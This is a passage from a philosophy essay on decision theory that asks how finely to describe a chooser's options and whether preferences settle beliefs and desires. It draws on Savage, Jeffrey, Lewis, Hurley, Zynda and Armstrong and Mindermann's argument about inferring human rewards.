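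The model can also be tested on shares that Herb has never considered. In the 2016 paper, Dietrich and List point out that properties can recombine in new ways, which allows predictions about unobserved settings. Filipović gives a variant of the story in which Herb thinks that shares in Italian carmakers will do worse than shares in German ones because of Italy's subordination to Germany in the Second World War. Filipović uses it to show that a ban on purely relational labels, such as "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", would not exclude Herb. But Herb's belief implies that he should also turn down Ferrari when the alternative is BMW, while the relational label implies nothing about Ferrari. The variant is easier to criticise too, because it rests on a forecast. If history did depress Fiat's returns, it would depress them just as much when the alternative was Renault.

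According to Heim's *Getting the Description Right* (2013), Paul Anand argued in 1990 that redescribing apparently intransitive behaviour in transitive terms is necessarily ad hoc, arbitrary and self-defeating. Heim answers that Anand relies on two questionable assumptions: that observable choice is the only criterion for describing preferences, and that descriptive and normative decision theory are separate. In Heim's example, Jane prefers a to b and b to c but finally picks c over a, perhaps because new information has turned c into a different option, c*.

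Anand seems to be right about any label read off Herb's three purchases. Such a label fits because it was made to fit them, and countless others would have fit too. But "necessarily" is too strong, because someone who claims that Herb dislikes Italian shares next to German ones could turn out to be wrong if he later buys Ferrari shares.

Such tests narrow down the properties that move Herb, but they don't always identify a single one. He might object to Volkswagen because it is German, because it is the largest of the three companies, or because of its place on the broker's list. The adviser can separate these by finding a small German carmaker or printing a new list. If two properties always occur together in Herb's life, and he has no settled disposition for cases where only one is present, there may be no fact about which he dislikes. This indeterminacy would not help muddled Herb, since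 none of the candidate properties moves him.

### The best interpretation of Herb as a whole

As an interpretivist, Donald Davidson would ask which overall interpretation makes the most sense of Herb. He thought that interpreters must be charitable and look for a theory on which the person is "consistent, a believer of true beliefs, and a lover of the good" (quoted in Beesley 2011, *Making sense of reasons*). Interpreters judge this by their own standards. Charity allows them to attribute some errors to the person, but errors must be the exception.

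Beesley illustrates the problem with a cricketer, Ann, who hits an easy catch and is out. She may have wanted to stay in and misjudged the ball, or wanted an early lunch and judged it perfectly. The stroke alone fits both explanations, because a change in the belief we attribute to her can compensate for a change in the desire. An interpreter would want to know whether she swore, whether she had skipped breakfast, and how she usually plays.

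Davidson's principle of charity gives reasons for and against both accounts of Herb. The finer description makes him consistent, but it also attributes to him hatreds that most interpreters don't share or understand. The story about muddled yardsticks gives him familiar desires but also attributes a mistake to him. The principle includes no fixed rule for weighing one inconsistency against three strange feelings.

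The rest of Herb's life can still make it easy to decide whether he has these hatreds or made a mistake. If he won't park next to a Volkswagen and has fallen out with a cousin over Renault, the hatreds explain much more than his three purchases. If he is otherwise an ordinary careful investor, it would be odd to credit him with hatreds that explain nothing else just to spare him one error, since people do make mistakes when they compare three things two at a time. In Filipović's example, Herb announces an interest in return and shows no other sign of the hatreds, so a charitable interpreter who did not have Filipović's word for them would probably conclude that Herb was muddled.

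The evidence about Herb might also be evenly balanced, with enough odd behaviour to support the hatreds and enough attention to money to make them doubtful. A mentalist would then say that there is a fact about Herb which the evidence doesn't reveal. An interpretivist would say that if two interpretations fit all the evidence equally well, no further fact makes one of them right.

Filipović notes that on explanatory readings of decision theory, we charitably assume that people maximise expected utility and use that assumption to interpret what they do. Guala's view of preferences as dispositions fits such a reading, which treats the theory as a tool for organising the attitudes we attribute to people. It is then not a serious problem if transitivity excludes no pattern of choice, because the theory isn't meant to exclude any. Filipović therefore considers the individuation problem less serious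 for descriptive purposes than for a theory of how people ought to choose. Even on this reading, though, we can attribute the wrong attitudes to someone. Anyone who described muddled Herb as hating pairings would mispredict what he does when he sees the forecast.

### Limits on what anyone can prefer

David Lewis thought that fit with behaviour could never settle what a person believes and wants, and he gives a short proof in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). An interpretation assigns each possible world a probability, C, and a value, V, and it fits if the subject always does what is best given C and V. Lewis considers two worlds that are exactly alike in the subject's evidence and behaviour but differ in everything the subject never observes.

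For simplicity, consider only two worlds, one where the unobserved parts of the universe are pleasant and one where they are horrible. A sensible interpretation of Herb might give the pleasant world a probability of 0.9 and a value of 10, and the horrible world a probability of 0.1 and a value of −10. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. If we swap the two worlds' probabilities and values, we get an interpretation in which Herb is nearly certain that the unobserved universe is horrible, and is delighted about it. The expected value is still 8. Herb's behaviour depends only on the worlds' combined probability and on this expected value, so both interpretations fit everything he does or would do.

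Since people do have fairly definite beliefs and desires, Lewis concludes that something else must help to fix them. An interpretation must attribute attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the subject's life, including mistaken beliefs if the subject has been deceived. It must also favour eligible contents, which are those that do not involve severely unnatural properties. In Lewis's example, we should attribute a basic desire for long life, rather than a desire for long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

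"Fiat, unless the alternative is Volkswagen" has much the same form as the desire about Mondays, so Lewis's presumption counts against the finer description of Herb. Lewis calls such presumptions defeasible, and Herb's biography could defeat this one. If he once sold Volkswagen to buy Fiat and lost his house, we could understand why he can't bear to do it again, and the label would be shorthand for something people do mind. If nothing like that had happened to him, the hatred would be much harder to attribute.

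It isn't obvious what makes a property natural enough. Lewis's most natural properties belong to fundamental physics, which includes neither cowardice nor Herb's pairings. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, argues that naturalness matters to content in Lewis's theory only because it matters to rationality. We read people as believing that emeralds are green, rather than green if seen so far and some other colour otherwise, because their evidence makes only the first belief reasonable. Weatherson distinguishes this kind of naturalness from the kind that matters to laws of physics. An interpreter who follows him can ignore physics and ask what someone in Herb's position could sensibly care about.

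On this view, the unreasonableness of a preference is evidence that Herb does not have it. The broker's two replies are still different claims, because other evidence can outweigh this and show that Herb does have an unreasonable preference. But an interpreter can't settle whether the description is true without some idea of what is reasonable, which is uncomfortable for a moderate Humean. The Humean's best reply is probably to take "reasonable" to mean something like "to be expected of human beings", so that the interpreter predicts what people want without telling them what to want.

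The philosopher Susan Hurley would go further. In one of her examples, which Beesley discusses, someone prefers apples to oranges and oranges to pears, then takes a pear over an apple. To make these choices consistent, we can say that the preferred apple was green and the rejected one red. If that doesn't fit, we could say that the preferred apple had leaves on it, or that there were bananas in the shop. Hurley infers that the formal rules of decision theory leave the content of preferences radically indeterminate, and that there must be limits on the distinctions a preference can depend on. For example, it is easier to attribute to someone a preference for love over money than a preference for love over money except on alternate Wednesdays.

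These limits cannot come from the agent's actual preferences, because they are supposed to help determine what those preferences are. Hurley also considers preferences between whole lives, which compare being one person, with all of that person's tastes and circumstances, to being another. If we treat every difference between people as part of what they are comparing, the choosers themselves are all alike, and we might expect them to agree on a single ranking. But then nothing about the choosers determines which distinctions they draw. They might rank lives by their happiness, or by their happiness on every day except the 2,011th.

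Hurley answers that values set the limits. Living longer and avoiding pain are worth something to creatures like us, and a preference that draws distinctions of this sort is eligible. Hurley thinks values depend partly on what people choose, since what is valuable for human beings depends partly on human nature, which includes dispositions to choose. But values are not just a product of preferences.

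This account separates Maurice from Herb more sharply than the others do. Courage is a value, so we can easily attribute to Maurice a preference that distinguishes staying at home as a coward from staying at home innocently. No value seems to depend on which shares are listed next to each other on a broker's list, so the finer description of Herb's preferences is very probably false. The relevant evidence is largely about what is good for human beings, and new facts about Herb matter less. The account gives no clear answer where values are in dispute. For example, someone who thinks loyalty to one's country has value might accept that an Italian Herb could distinguish selling out to Germans from selling out to the French.

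Beesley wants to keep the limits without appealing to values, and suggests it may just be a fact about creatures we can interpret that they draw some distinctions and not others. But "cowardly" already seems to be an evaluation. Beesley replies that it has a descriptive part, which might be enough to make the distinction eligible. Beesley also concludes that a person who has an ineligible preference, or lacks a common one, has made no rational error, which a Humean should welcome.

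Limits of this sort apply to a person's preferences taken together. Someone whose desires were all like the desire about Mondays would be impossible to understand, but a mostly ordinary Herb could have one or two bizarre hatreds. So under either Lewis's limits or Beesley's, the oddity of the hatreds is not enough to show that Herb doesn't have them. We can use these limits to decide how much evidence to ask for before attributing the hatreds to him.

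### Trading simplicity against fit

A theorist who wants to avoid judgements about what is reasonable could look for the simplest description that fits Herb's choices well enough. The ranking Fiat, Renault, Volkswagen has three options and fits two of his three choices, while the finer ranking has four options and fits all three. With so few choices, it is a matter of taste whether fitting one more is worth adding an option.

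If Herb faced each pair ten times and always chose as before, the coarse ranking would match 20 of the 30 choices and the finer one would match all 30. Ten identical mismatches would look more like a gap in the coarse ranking than like slips by Herb. But they wouldn't show that Herb hates anything, because muddled Herb would make the same 30 choices if he kept using the same three yardsticks, and a description of his yardsticks is hardly more complicated than a list of hatreds. The theorist needs choices on which the two explanations differ, such as those Herb would make after seeing the forecast.

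How simple a description is also depends on the language we state it in. If English had a single word for a Fiat share that someone could have swapped for a Volkswagen share, the description of Herb's ranking would be as short as anyone else's. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, explains how Lewis deals with the same problem in theories of meaning. Lewis measures each property by the length of its shortest definition in a language whose predicates stand only for perfectly natural properties. On Williams's reading, Lewis then adds up the lengths for the whole theory and weighs the total against how well the theory fits the way people use their words.

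This measure gives strange results for preferences. Beesley compares wanting sleep when one isn't tired with wanting it when one isn't tired but has to fly to Australia early the next morning to give a talk about exhaustion. The first desire is a little puzzling and the second is easy to understand, but the second would take far longer to state in the language of physics. Beesley sets simplicity aside for this reason. In an earlier paper, *Eligibility and inscrutability* (2007), Williams argued that Lewis's proposal is well motivated but severely limited even in its original use. A measure based on everyday language would do better with the traveller's desire, but only because everyday language already has words for what people tend to care about. The theorist would then be relying on the judgements that the measure was meant to replace.

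### Whether Herb has preferences at all

All of these accounts assume that Herb has some ranking, or at least some definite desires, for a description to capture. Adrian Piper denies that people with cyclic choices have genuine preferences. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper describes Rex, who orders three options in a circle because he does not recall earlier comparisons when he makes later ones. Piper concludes that Rex has not ranked the options at all. In *Volume II*, Piper quotes Leonard Savage's remark about discovering a cycle in his own preferences, that "at least one among them is not a preference at all".

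Piper sets two conditions for a genuine preference. The chooser must be able to apply the idea of one thing ranking above another consistently over time, and must remember, while comparing two options, how they relate to the third. Piper argues that a chooser who meets both conditions will produce a transitive ranking. If Piper is right and Herb has lost track, it would be a mistake to ask which preferences he really has. The finer description would be false of him because it attributes a ranking to him when he has only made three selections.

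Piper treats Gertrude more gently. She prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla because it is sweeter, vanilla to coffee for its taste, and coffee to chocolate for its smoother texture. She has a good reason each time, but she has not ranked sweetness, taste and texture against each other. If she put sweetness first and taste second, she would rank chocolate above vanilla and vanilla above coffee. If she put texture first, coffee would move to the top. Muddled Herb is in much the same position, and needs to decide whether to trust growth, dividends or tips rather than treat Fiat as two different options.

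Maurice is harder for Piper to explain. He remembers that he prefers home to Rome and Rome to the mountains, yet he chooses the mountains over home. Piper requires only that an option not rank both above and below another at the same time and in the same respect, so Piper could say that Maurice ranks home high in one respect and low in another. But hating Herb also has a good memory and can say the same. To rule him out, Piper would have to explain why cowardice counts as a respect in which options can differ, but the other items on a broker's list do not. So the idea of a genuine preference works well for people who have lost track of their comparisons, but it does not determine how finely to describe the options of people who remember them.

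### Leaving the description to another theory, or keeping it coarse

Mamou would leave it to a separate theory to decide whether "Fiat" is one option or two, since decision theory assumes that the description it is given is already maximally relevant to the agent. Filipović replies that this assumption does not exclude Herb, because which shares appear together is "very relevant" to him. Herb would therefore include four options in his description from the start.

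The reply is correct about hating Herb, but not about muddled Herb or biased Herb. Muddled Herb cares about return, and a description that includes everything he cares about contains only one Fiat. His choices then form a cycle, which violates transitivity. The assumption of maximal relevance therefore does exclude some redescriptions, namely those that are false of the agent. Filipović's broader complaint, that an agent's reasons for a cycle will also justify splitting an option in two, does not apply to people who have only made a mistake. A reason for ranking an option lower also need not be a feature that the person dislikes. Biased Herb would say that he ranks Fiat lower because it will earn less. That is a forecast about Fiat, and correcting it would remove the cycle without adding a second Fiat.

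However, Mamou's view has a drawback. If the separate theory of descriptions has to determine what an agent cares about, it must include some account like the ones above, and those accounts differ on the hating Herb. Lewis and Hurley would demand strong evidence before accepting that such a person exists, while Dietrich and List's model can represent him as easily as anyone else.

Filipović's own proposal is to keep outcomes coarse and give up transitivity as a universal rule. Then no one would need to check whether a finer description is true, because Herb's feelings about a pairing would be among his reasons for ranking Fiat where he does. Filipović also considers keeping the standard theory with weaker axioms, but thinks that weakening every axiom that faces the same problem would leave a theory with very little content.

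The alternative is to let the rules vary with the kind of decision, and Filipović cites several precedents. Herbert Simon held that people should maximise only where the conditions for it are met, and should otherwise take an option that is good enough. Walter Veit defends a pluralism with several valid theories of rational choice. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler connect rationality with being able to defend the way one reached a decision against criticism. Filipović says most about Gerd Gigerenzer, for whom a rule of choice is rational in a given environment if it does better there than its rivals, by standards such as accuracy, frugality and efficiency. One of Gigerenzer's rules is called take-the-best. As Filipović describes it, a person looks through the options and stops at the first acceptable one, which is close to Simon's advice. (In its usual form, the rule compares options by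 the most informative cue, and turns to the next cue only if that one does not separate them.)

In the blog post *Objects of revealed preference*, Schwarz objects to the coarse descriptions. Economists who restrict outcomes to bundles of goods can represent someone's preference for an apple over a banana, but not their concern for what is left for the next person. People do care about such things, so the resulting utilities often misrepresent their values. Filipović can answer that these concerns still count as reasons for the ranking. But this answer works only if the theory includes reasons as well as outcomes and rankings, and the standard theory doesn't include reasons.

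The proposal can give intuitive verdicts on both main cases. Investment looks like an area where people have a single measurable aim, so transitivity should hold there and Herb is at fault. Holidays involve boredom, fear and self-respect, so Maurice's cyclic preferences can be rational. Filipović instead suggests that intransitive preferences can be rational when someone ranks options by two or more characteristics that matter only in some comparisons. Muddled Herb considers only one characteristic, so his preferences should still be transitive. Hating Herb considers both return and the pairings, which seems to put him in the same position as Maurice. We would still have to find out what moves Herb to know which rule applies to him.

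## One set of preferences, several sets of beliefs and desires

The adviser could distinguish the three Herbs because they would choose differently after seeing a reliable forecast. Such tests do not always work, because two people can rank every option the same way, including options nobody will ever offer them, and still seem to differ in what they believe and want. We can therefore attribute different beliefs and desires to a person without changing their ranking of the options. But if a preference gets its content from the beliefs and desires behind it, it matters whether there is a fact about which beliefs and desires the person has.

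### Two stallholders and the weather

Ines and Olga each run a market stall and have to decide the night before what to sell. Umbrellas bring in £100 if it rains and £20 if it stays dry. Ice cream brings in £10 if it rains and £90 if it stays dry. Newspapers bring in £55 either way.

Ines gives rain and no rain a probability of 1/2 each, and a pound is always worth one unit of utility to her. Olga gives rain a probability of 1/3. Because her roof leaks, she needs money more when it rains, so a pound is worth 3/2 units to her then and 3/4 otherwise.

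| | Expected utility for Ines | Expected utility for Olga |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 20 = 60 | 1/3 × 150 + 2/3 × 15 = 60 |
| Newspapers | 1/2 × 55 + 1/2 × 55 = 55 | 1/3 × 82.5 + 2/3 × 41.25 = 55 |
| Ice cream | 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 90 = 50 | 1/3 × 15 + 2/3 × 67.5 = 50 |

They would agree about anything else they could sell. If an act leads to outcome x in rain and y otherwise, and u gives Ines's utilities, its expected utility for Olga is

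1/3 × 3/2 u(x) + 2/3 × 3/4 u(y) = 1/2 u(x) + 1/2 u(y),

which is its expected utility for Ines. Elliott gives the general recipe. Replace the probability p of each state with any other probability q, as long as q is above zero wherever p is, and multiply the utilities in that state by p/q. A third stallholder could be 99% sure of a dry day and still have these preferences, if a pound mattered 99 times as much to her in the rain.

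Bets don't reveal the difference between Ines and Olga either. Each is indifferent between £10 if it rains and £10 if it doesn't, although Olga thinks a dry day is twice as likely as a wet one. Even a new forecast may not reveal the difference. If it doubles the odds of rain for both women, Ines now thinks rain is twice as likely as not and Olga thinks it's an even chance, but they still rank every act alike.

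Mending Olga's roof would help distinguish her from Ines. If a pound then mattered equally to Olga in all weathers, she would switch to selling ice cream, while Ines would go on selling umbrellas. So we can find a difference between them if we count what people would choose in changed circumstances. But in using this test we assume that the repair changes what Olga wants and not what she expects of the weather, and we can't establish that from her choices alone.

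### What Savage's theorem assumes

This is compatible with Savage's theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, if an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, exactly one probability function represents the agent's beliefs, and the utilities are fixed apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. But the theorem covers only utilities that depend on the outcome alone, not on the state of the world. Olga's utilities also depend on the weather, so applying the theorem to her preferences, with sums of money as the outcomes, gives Ines's probabilities.

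One of Savage's axioms, State Neutrality, requires an agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state. It excludes someone who prefers lemonade to cocoa on hot days and the reverse on cold ones, if "lemonade" and "cocoa" are the only outcomes. But Olga satisfies it, because she prefers more money to less in any weather. The axiom doesn't restrict how much each outcome matters in each state.

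Savage defined comparative belief in terms of preference. On his definition, an agent considers one event at least as likely as another if she likes staking a prize on the first at least as much as staking it on the second. Olga is indifferent between staking £10 on rain and staking it on a dry day, so by definition she considers them equally likely. If she in fact expects a dry day, the definition is wrong about her beliefs.

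Savage could reply that "£10" is a poor description of what Olga gets. We could distinguish £10 with water coming through the ceiling from £10 in a dry house. But the theorem covers every way of assigning outcomes to states, so Olga would then have to rank impossible acts, like the constant acts in the boat example. One such act gives her £10 with rain coming through the ceiling on a dry day. The more detail a theorist adds to make State Neutrality plausible, the more of these impossible acts the agent has to rank.

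A theorist could also count outcomes as the same when they give Olga equal relief. £10 in rain would then be the same outcome as £20 on a dry day, since 10 × 3/2 = 20 × 3/4. Applied to amounts of relief, Savage's theorem gives rain a probability of 1/3. So the probability is unique only once the theorist has decided which outcomes count as the same, and the theorem alone can't determine what Olga believes.

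### Why Bolker and Jeffrey's theorem gives less

Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids the impossible acts. In it, people have beliefs and desires about the same things, namely propositions, such as that it rains or that Olga sells umbrellas. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if the proposition were true:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ given p).

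In this theory, agents only have to rank propositions they consider possible. Ethan Bolker proved its representation theorem in the 1960s. But even if an agent's preferences satisfy all of Bolker's axioms, several probability functions may fit them, and these may differ on which of two propositions is more likely.

A gardener who hopes for rain gives it a probability of 1/2 and a desirability of 1, and gives dry weather a probability of 1/2 and a desirability of −1. The average desirability, weighted by probability, is 0. If we multiply each probability by 1 − D/3, where D is the original desirability, and divide each desirability by the same factor, rain has probability 1/3 and desirability 3/2, and dry weather has probability 2/3 and desirability −3/4. The weighted average is still 0, and rain still ranks above it and dry weather below.

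The recipe also works with more possibilities, provided that the average desirability is 0 at the start. A proposition with desirability D ends up with desirability D/(1 − D/3), which rises with D as long as D stays below 3, so the propositions keep their order. If desirability had no upper limit, the factor 1 − D/3 would be negative for some propositions and the recipe would fail. A similar recipe that adds a multiple of D instead of subtracting it needs a lower limit. Preferences therefore determine a single probability function when desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit.

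The gardener's multipliers are the same ones that turned Ines's beliefs and desires into Olga's. Savage's theorem excludes Olga's utilities by assuming that an outcome has the same value whatever the weather. Jeffrey's theory doesn't assume this, because the things people desire can include the weather.

The encyclopedia suggests that economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory because they distrust claims about beliefs that preferences cannot establish. James Joyce, by contrast, thinks we should not expect reasonable conditions on preference to determine what someone believes, and that Savage gets this result only by imposing conditions that are too strong. Joyce notes that anyone who wants a unique answer can add conditions on which propositions the agent finds more likely. Richard Bradley gets one by adding preferences about conditionals, such as "if it rains, the market will close".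 Joyce's repair seems more candid, since it treats comparative belief as a separate attitude with its own evidence.

### Beliefs on a scale from one to ten

Another way to keep the preferences fixed is to change the decision rule. The standard example comes from Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000). Let Zoe have all of Ines's preferences, but let her degree of belief b in any event be nine times Ines's probability plus one:

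b(E) = 9p(E) + 1.

Zoe believes impossible things to degree 1, certain things to degree 10, rain to degree 5.5, and no rain to degree 5.5. These degrees break the laws of probability, which require that certain things get degree 1 and that the degrees for rain and no rain add up to the degree for certain things. Hers add up to 11 rather than 10.

Zoe does not maximise expected utility. In Elliott's statement of her rule, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by her degree of belief in the event that leads to it, subtracts the utility once, and adds up the results:

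V = Σ [b(E) × u(E) − u(E)],

where u(E) is the utility of what the act yields if E happens. Substituting 9p(E) + 1 for b(E) leaves Σ 9p(E) × u(E), which is nine times the expected utility. Umbrellas score 4.5 × 100 + 4.5 × 20 = 540 for Zoe, newspapers 495 and ice cream 450. Multiplying every total by nine changes no ranking.

Zynda used the case against the familiar argument that if we can represent rational people's preferences with probabilities, then their beliefs obey the laws of probability. But we can represent the same preferences with Zoe's numbers, which don't obey those laws, unless we simply assume that people maximise expected utility.

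One could reply that Zoe is just Ines on a different scale. Elliott agrees, and compares Zoe's beliefs with lengths. To find the length of two planks laid end to end, we normally add their lengths. We could instead write down 10 to the power of each plank's length in metres, and multiply the results. Laws that mention length would look different, but the planks would not have changed. Elliott constructs a similar scale for belief, with a rule that multiplies where Ines adds. On this scale, umbrellas score 10⁶⁰, newspapers 10⁵⁵ and ice cream 10⁵⁰.

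Elliott requires more than matching preferences for two descriptions to be equivalent, since otherwise Olga would also be Ines on a different scale. Beliefs and desires must each be convertible separately, number by number, with the preferences unchanged. Zoe meets this requirement because 9p + 1 depends only on the probability and her utilities need no conversion. Olga does not, because Ines gives £10 a utility of 10, while Olga gives it 15 in rain and 7.5 otherwise, and no rule can convert 10 into both.

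Attitudes to risk raise a similar problem. Suppose Rafe believes in rain and in no rain to degree 1/4 each, but gives a 1/4 belief that he will do better the weight of a 1/2 belief. He values umbrellas at the 20 he is sure of plus half the possible gain of 80, which makes 60, the same as Ines. His overall ranking of acts can match hers too. On the usual reading, Elliott counts Rafe as psychologically different from Ines, because his doubts about the weather and his boldness are separate features of his mind that happen to cancel out. Elliott also allows a reading on which Rafe's two numbers describe in more detail what Ines's single number summarises.

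This is a convincing way to separate Zoe from Olga, but it only shows when two descriptions describe different minds. We still need other evidence to decide which mind someone has. Elliott also concedes that artificial ways of matching up ingredients might make more theories equivalent, and sets them aside as nonsense. That is probably right, but it relies on a judgement about which ways of dividing up a mind are natural, much like Lewis's judgements about eligible contents.

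### What instrumentalists and realists make of this

Instrumentalists treat degrees of belief and utilities as tools for organising preferences. Zynda accepts a view of this kind, and Elliott calls its supporters constructivists. On this view, "Olga" and "Zoe" are just longer ways of writing down Ines's preferences, and it is a mistake to ask which of them a given stallholder really is. Realists hold that beliefs and desires exist independently of preferences and help to cause them. For a realist, then, either a stallholder expects rain or she doesn't, even if she would sell umbrellas either way. Realists can still agree that Zoe's and Ines's numbers describe the same beliefs.

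Zynda also suggests that the only real features of a person's beliefs are those shared by every representation of the same preferences. Philosophers usually take this to mean that only the order in which the person ranks things by likelihood is real. We could say that someone considers rain more likely than snow, but not that they consider it much more likely.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that this loses too much. Hardly anyone would hesitate over whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but choosing between Bush and Dick Cheney as the alien would take more thought. The natural explanation is that the first two beliefs differ far more in strength than the last two. Elliott's comparison with length raises another problem for Zynda. Adding lengths in metres is meaningful even though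 lengths on the other scale multiply, so a feature can be real without appearing in the same form in every representation.

### Holmes with Moriarty's mind

Meacham and Weisberg mainly criticise the use of representation theorems to say what belief and desire are. They argue that a theorem proves only that we can represent someone who satisfies the axioms as maximising expected utility. This doesn't show that the person has the beliefs and desires in the representation, since we can also represent a cash machine as a bank clerk.

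In one thought experiment, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain course of action would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, but he still prefers to keep her safe and acts accordingly. Because Savage's theorem takes only preferences as its input, it still assigns Holmes the beliefs and desires he had before the blow.

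One might object that nobody could be like this, because anyone with Moriarty's beliefs and desires would have Moriarty's preferences. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection relies on a claim about how minds work that is not part of the theorem. They ask whether that claim is empirical or true by definition.

The theorem does badly as an empirical claim about actual people. Many people would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. Psychologists have found many such patterns, including violations of transitivity. Even as an approximation, the theorem fits the evidence less well than other theories at the same level of detail. The remaining option is to claim that the theorem would describe our beliefs and desires correctly if our preferences satisfied the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg reply that nobody has evidence about people so unlike us,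 who might have reached those preferences by some other rule, or might have utilities that depend on the state of the world, as Olga's do.

Making the claim true by definition protects it from contrary evidence, but the new terms then serve few of the purposes of the old ones. People who violate the axioms would have no degrees of belief, and there would be no point in telling those who satisfy them to maximise expected utility, because they would do so automatically.

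The same gap affects arguments about what people ought to do. Suppose that drinking a glass of old whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, but he pours it down the sink. His preferences as a whole still satisfy the axioms if they could belong to a puritan who maximises expected utility. Jones has made a mistake only if he ought to act on the beliefs and desires he actually has, and the theorem does not show that he ought to.

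David Christensen tried to fill the gap with a norm that anyone more confident of B than of A should prefer winning a desirable prize if B is true to winning it if A is true. Meacham and Weisberg reply that people can satisfy this norm without their beliefs obeying the laws of probability. Zoe satisfies it because her scale keeps events in the same order as Ines's. Olga violates it because she is more confident of a dry day and yet indifferent about where to stake £10. But her indifference seems reasonable, since the state of her roof makes the money worth more to her if it rains. The norm is more plausible if it covers only prizes that the person values equally in either event, but then we need to know the person's desires before we can apply it.

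This criticism is strong against anyone who defines belief and desire by a theorem, but weaker against anyone who uses the theorem only to measure them. In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, a study of the earliest such result, Bradley complains that decision theorists rarely distinguish measuring degrees of belief from justifying claims about them. If we already have good reason to think that the weather does not affect what money is worth to Ines, we can sensibly use her bets to measure how likely she thinks rain is.

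An interpretivist can accept most of this too, because the best overall interpretation of Holmes would take account of more than his preferences. If he gloats at the thought of Adler in danger and is disappointed when she escapes, these reactions are evidence that he has Moriarty's desires, although an interpreter would struggle to explain why he keeps rescuing her. For a stallholder, an interpreter would ask whether the roof leaks and whether rain surprises her. If it had rained on half of recent mornings and she knew it, charity would favour a belief of 1/2. Where all such evidence is evenly balanced, an interpretivist would say that there is no fact about whether she is more like Ines or Olga, even though there is a fact about which goods she prefers to sell.

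### A reward, a planner and two minus signs

Ines, Olga and Zoe are all good at getting what they want. If we also allow for people who are bad at it, many more interpretations fit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that we cannot solve this by choosing the simplest interpretation that fits.

Armstrong and Mindermann study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to work out what people want by watching what they do. They model a person as a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. They also suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation can add nothing.

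Any reward function then fits any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless. More worryingly, every interpretation has an opposite. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Given −R, it behaves as follows:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

If p maximises reward, −p minimises it. So someone who loves money and pursues it skilfully behaves exactly like someone who hates money and always does the worst possible job of avoiding it.

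Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an interpretation by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. Turning p and R into −p and −R takes only two minus signs, so the opposite interpretation is almost as simple as the original.

Some absurd interpretations are also close to the simplest possible. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that ignores rewards. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. A third reverses both parts of the second, giving a reward of -1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that always takes the lowest immediate reward. The shortest program for any interpretation that fits the person's behaviour can produce that behaviour by running its planner on its reward function, and a few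 more lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into any of these three interpretations. So none of them needs a program much longer than the shortest one that fits.

The proof assumes a programming language in which those few lines are short. One could invent a language that gives the interpretation we want the shortest possible name, but that would be choosing the answer in advance. The problem remains if we take running time into account, or if we limit the complexity of only the reward or only the planner.

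Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable interpretation of a human being would be considerably more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures disagree about which choices are mistakes, and even the same person changes their mind from one occasion to another. These are good reasons to expect complexity, but simplicity would fail to separate R from −R even without them.

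By Elliott's test, the opposite interpretation may be harmless. Golfers write down scores and try to keep them low, and nobody concludes that they want to lose. If −R is a score of this kind, then "minimises −R" and "maximises R" describe the same desires. The interpretation becomes harmful when someone separates the reward from the planner. A machine that attributed −R to a person and then set out to maximise it for them would give them the opposite of what they wanted. More generally, if we assume nothing about the planner, then whatever the machine does, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and gives the machine a loss at least half as large as the largest possible.

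People nevertheless attribute desires and mistakes to one another, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions that observation does not supply, which they call normative assumptions. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, restate the result in these terms. They also discuss simply asking people what they prefer, and warn that people may answer dishonestly or be swayed by the wording of the question. Trusting sincere answers most of the time would still be one such assumption. Another would be that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. This rules out interpreting someone as a skilful failure who hates money, but not the interpretation on which people want exactly what they do and never make mistakes.

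A realist might prefer to look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob is playing with great confidence. She calls, so they compare hands and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Each explanation corresponds to a short program that would produce this call. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

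Someone reading Alice's program could learn whether she wanted the money or Bob only if the variable labelled as Bob's behaviour really stood for Bob's behaviour. Nothing in a human brain has a label, so the realist would first need to explain what makes one of Alice's brain states represent the cards and another represent Bob.

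## The Allais gambles: adding disappointment to the outcomes

Armstrong and Mindermann let both a person's desires and the person's way of acting on them vary. Defenders of expected utility theory, by contrast, usually keep the rule that people maximise expected utility, and when a sensible person breaks it, they look for something the theorist left out of the outcomes. The best-known case is a pair of choices that the French economist Allais published in 1953.

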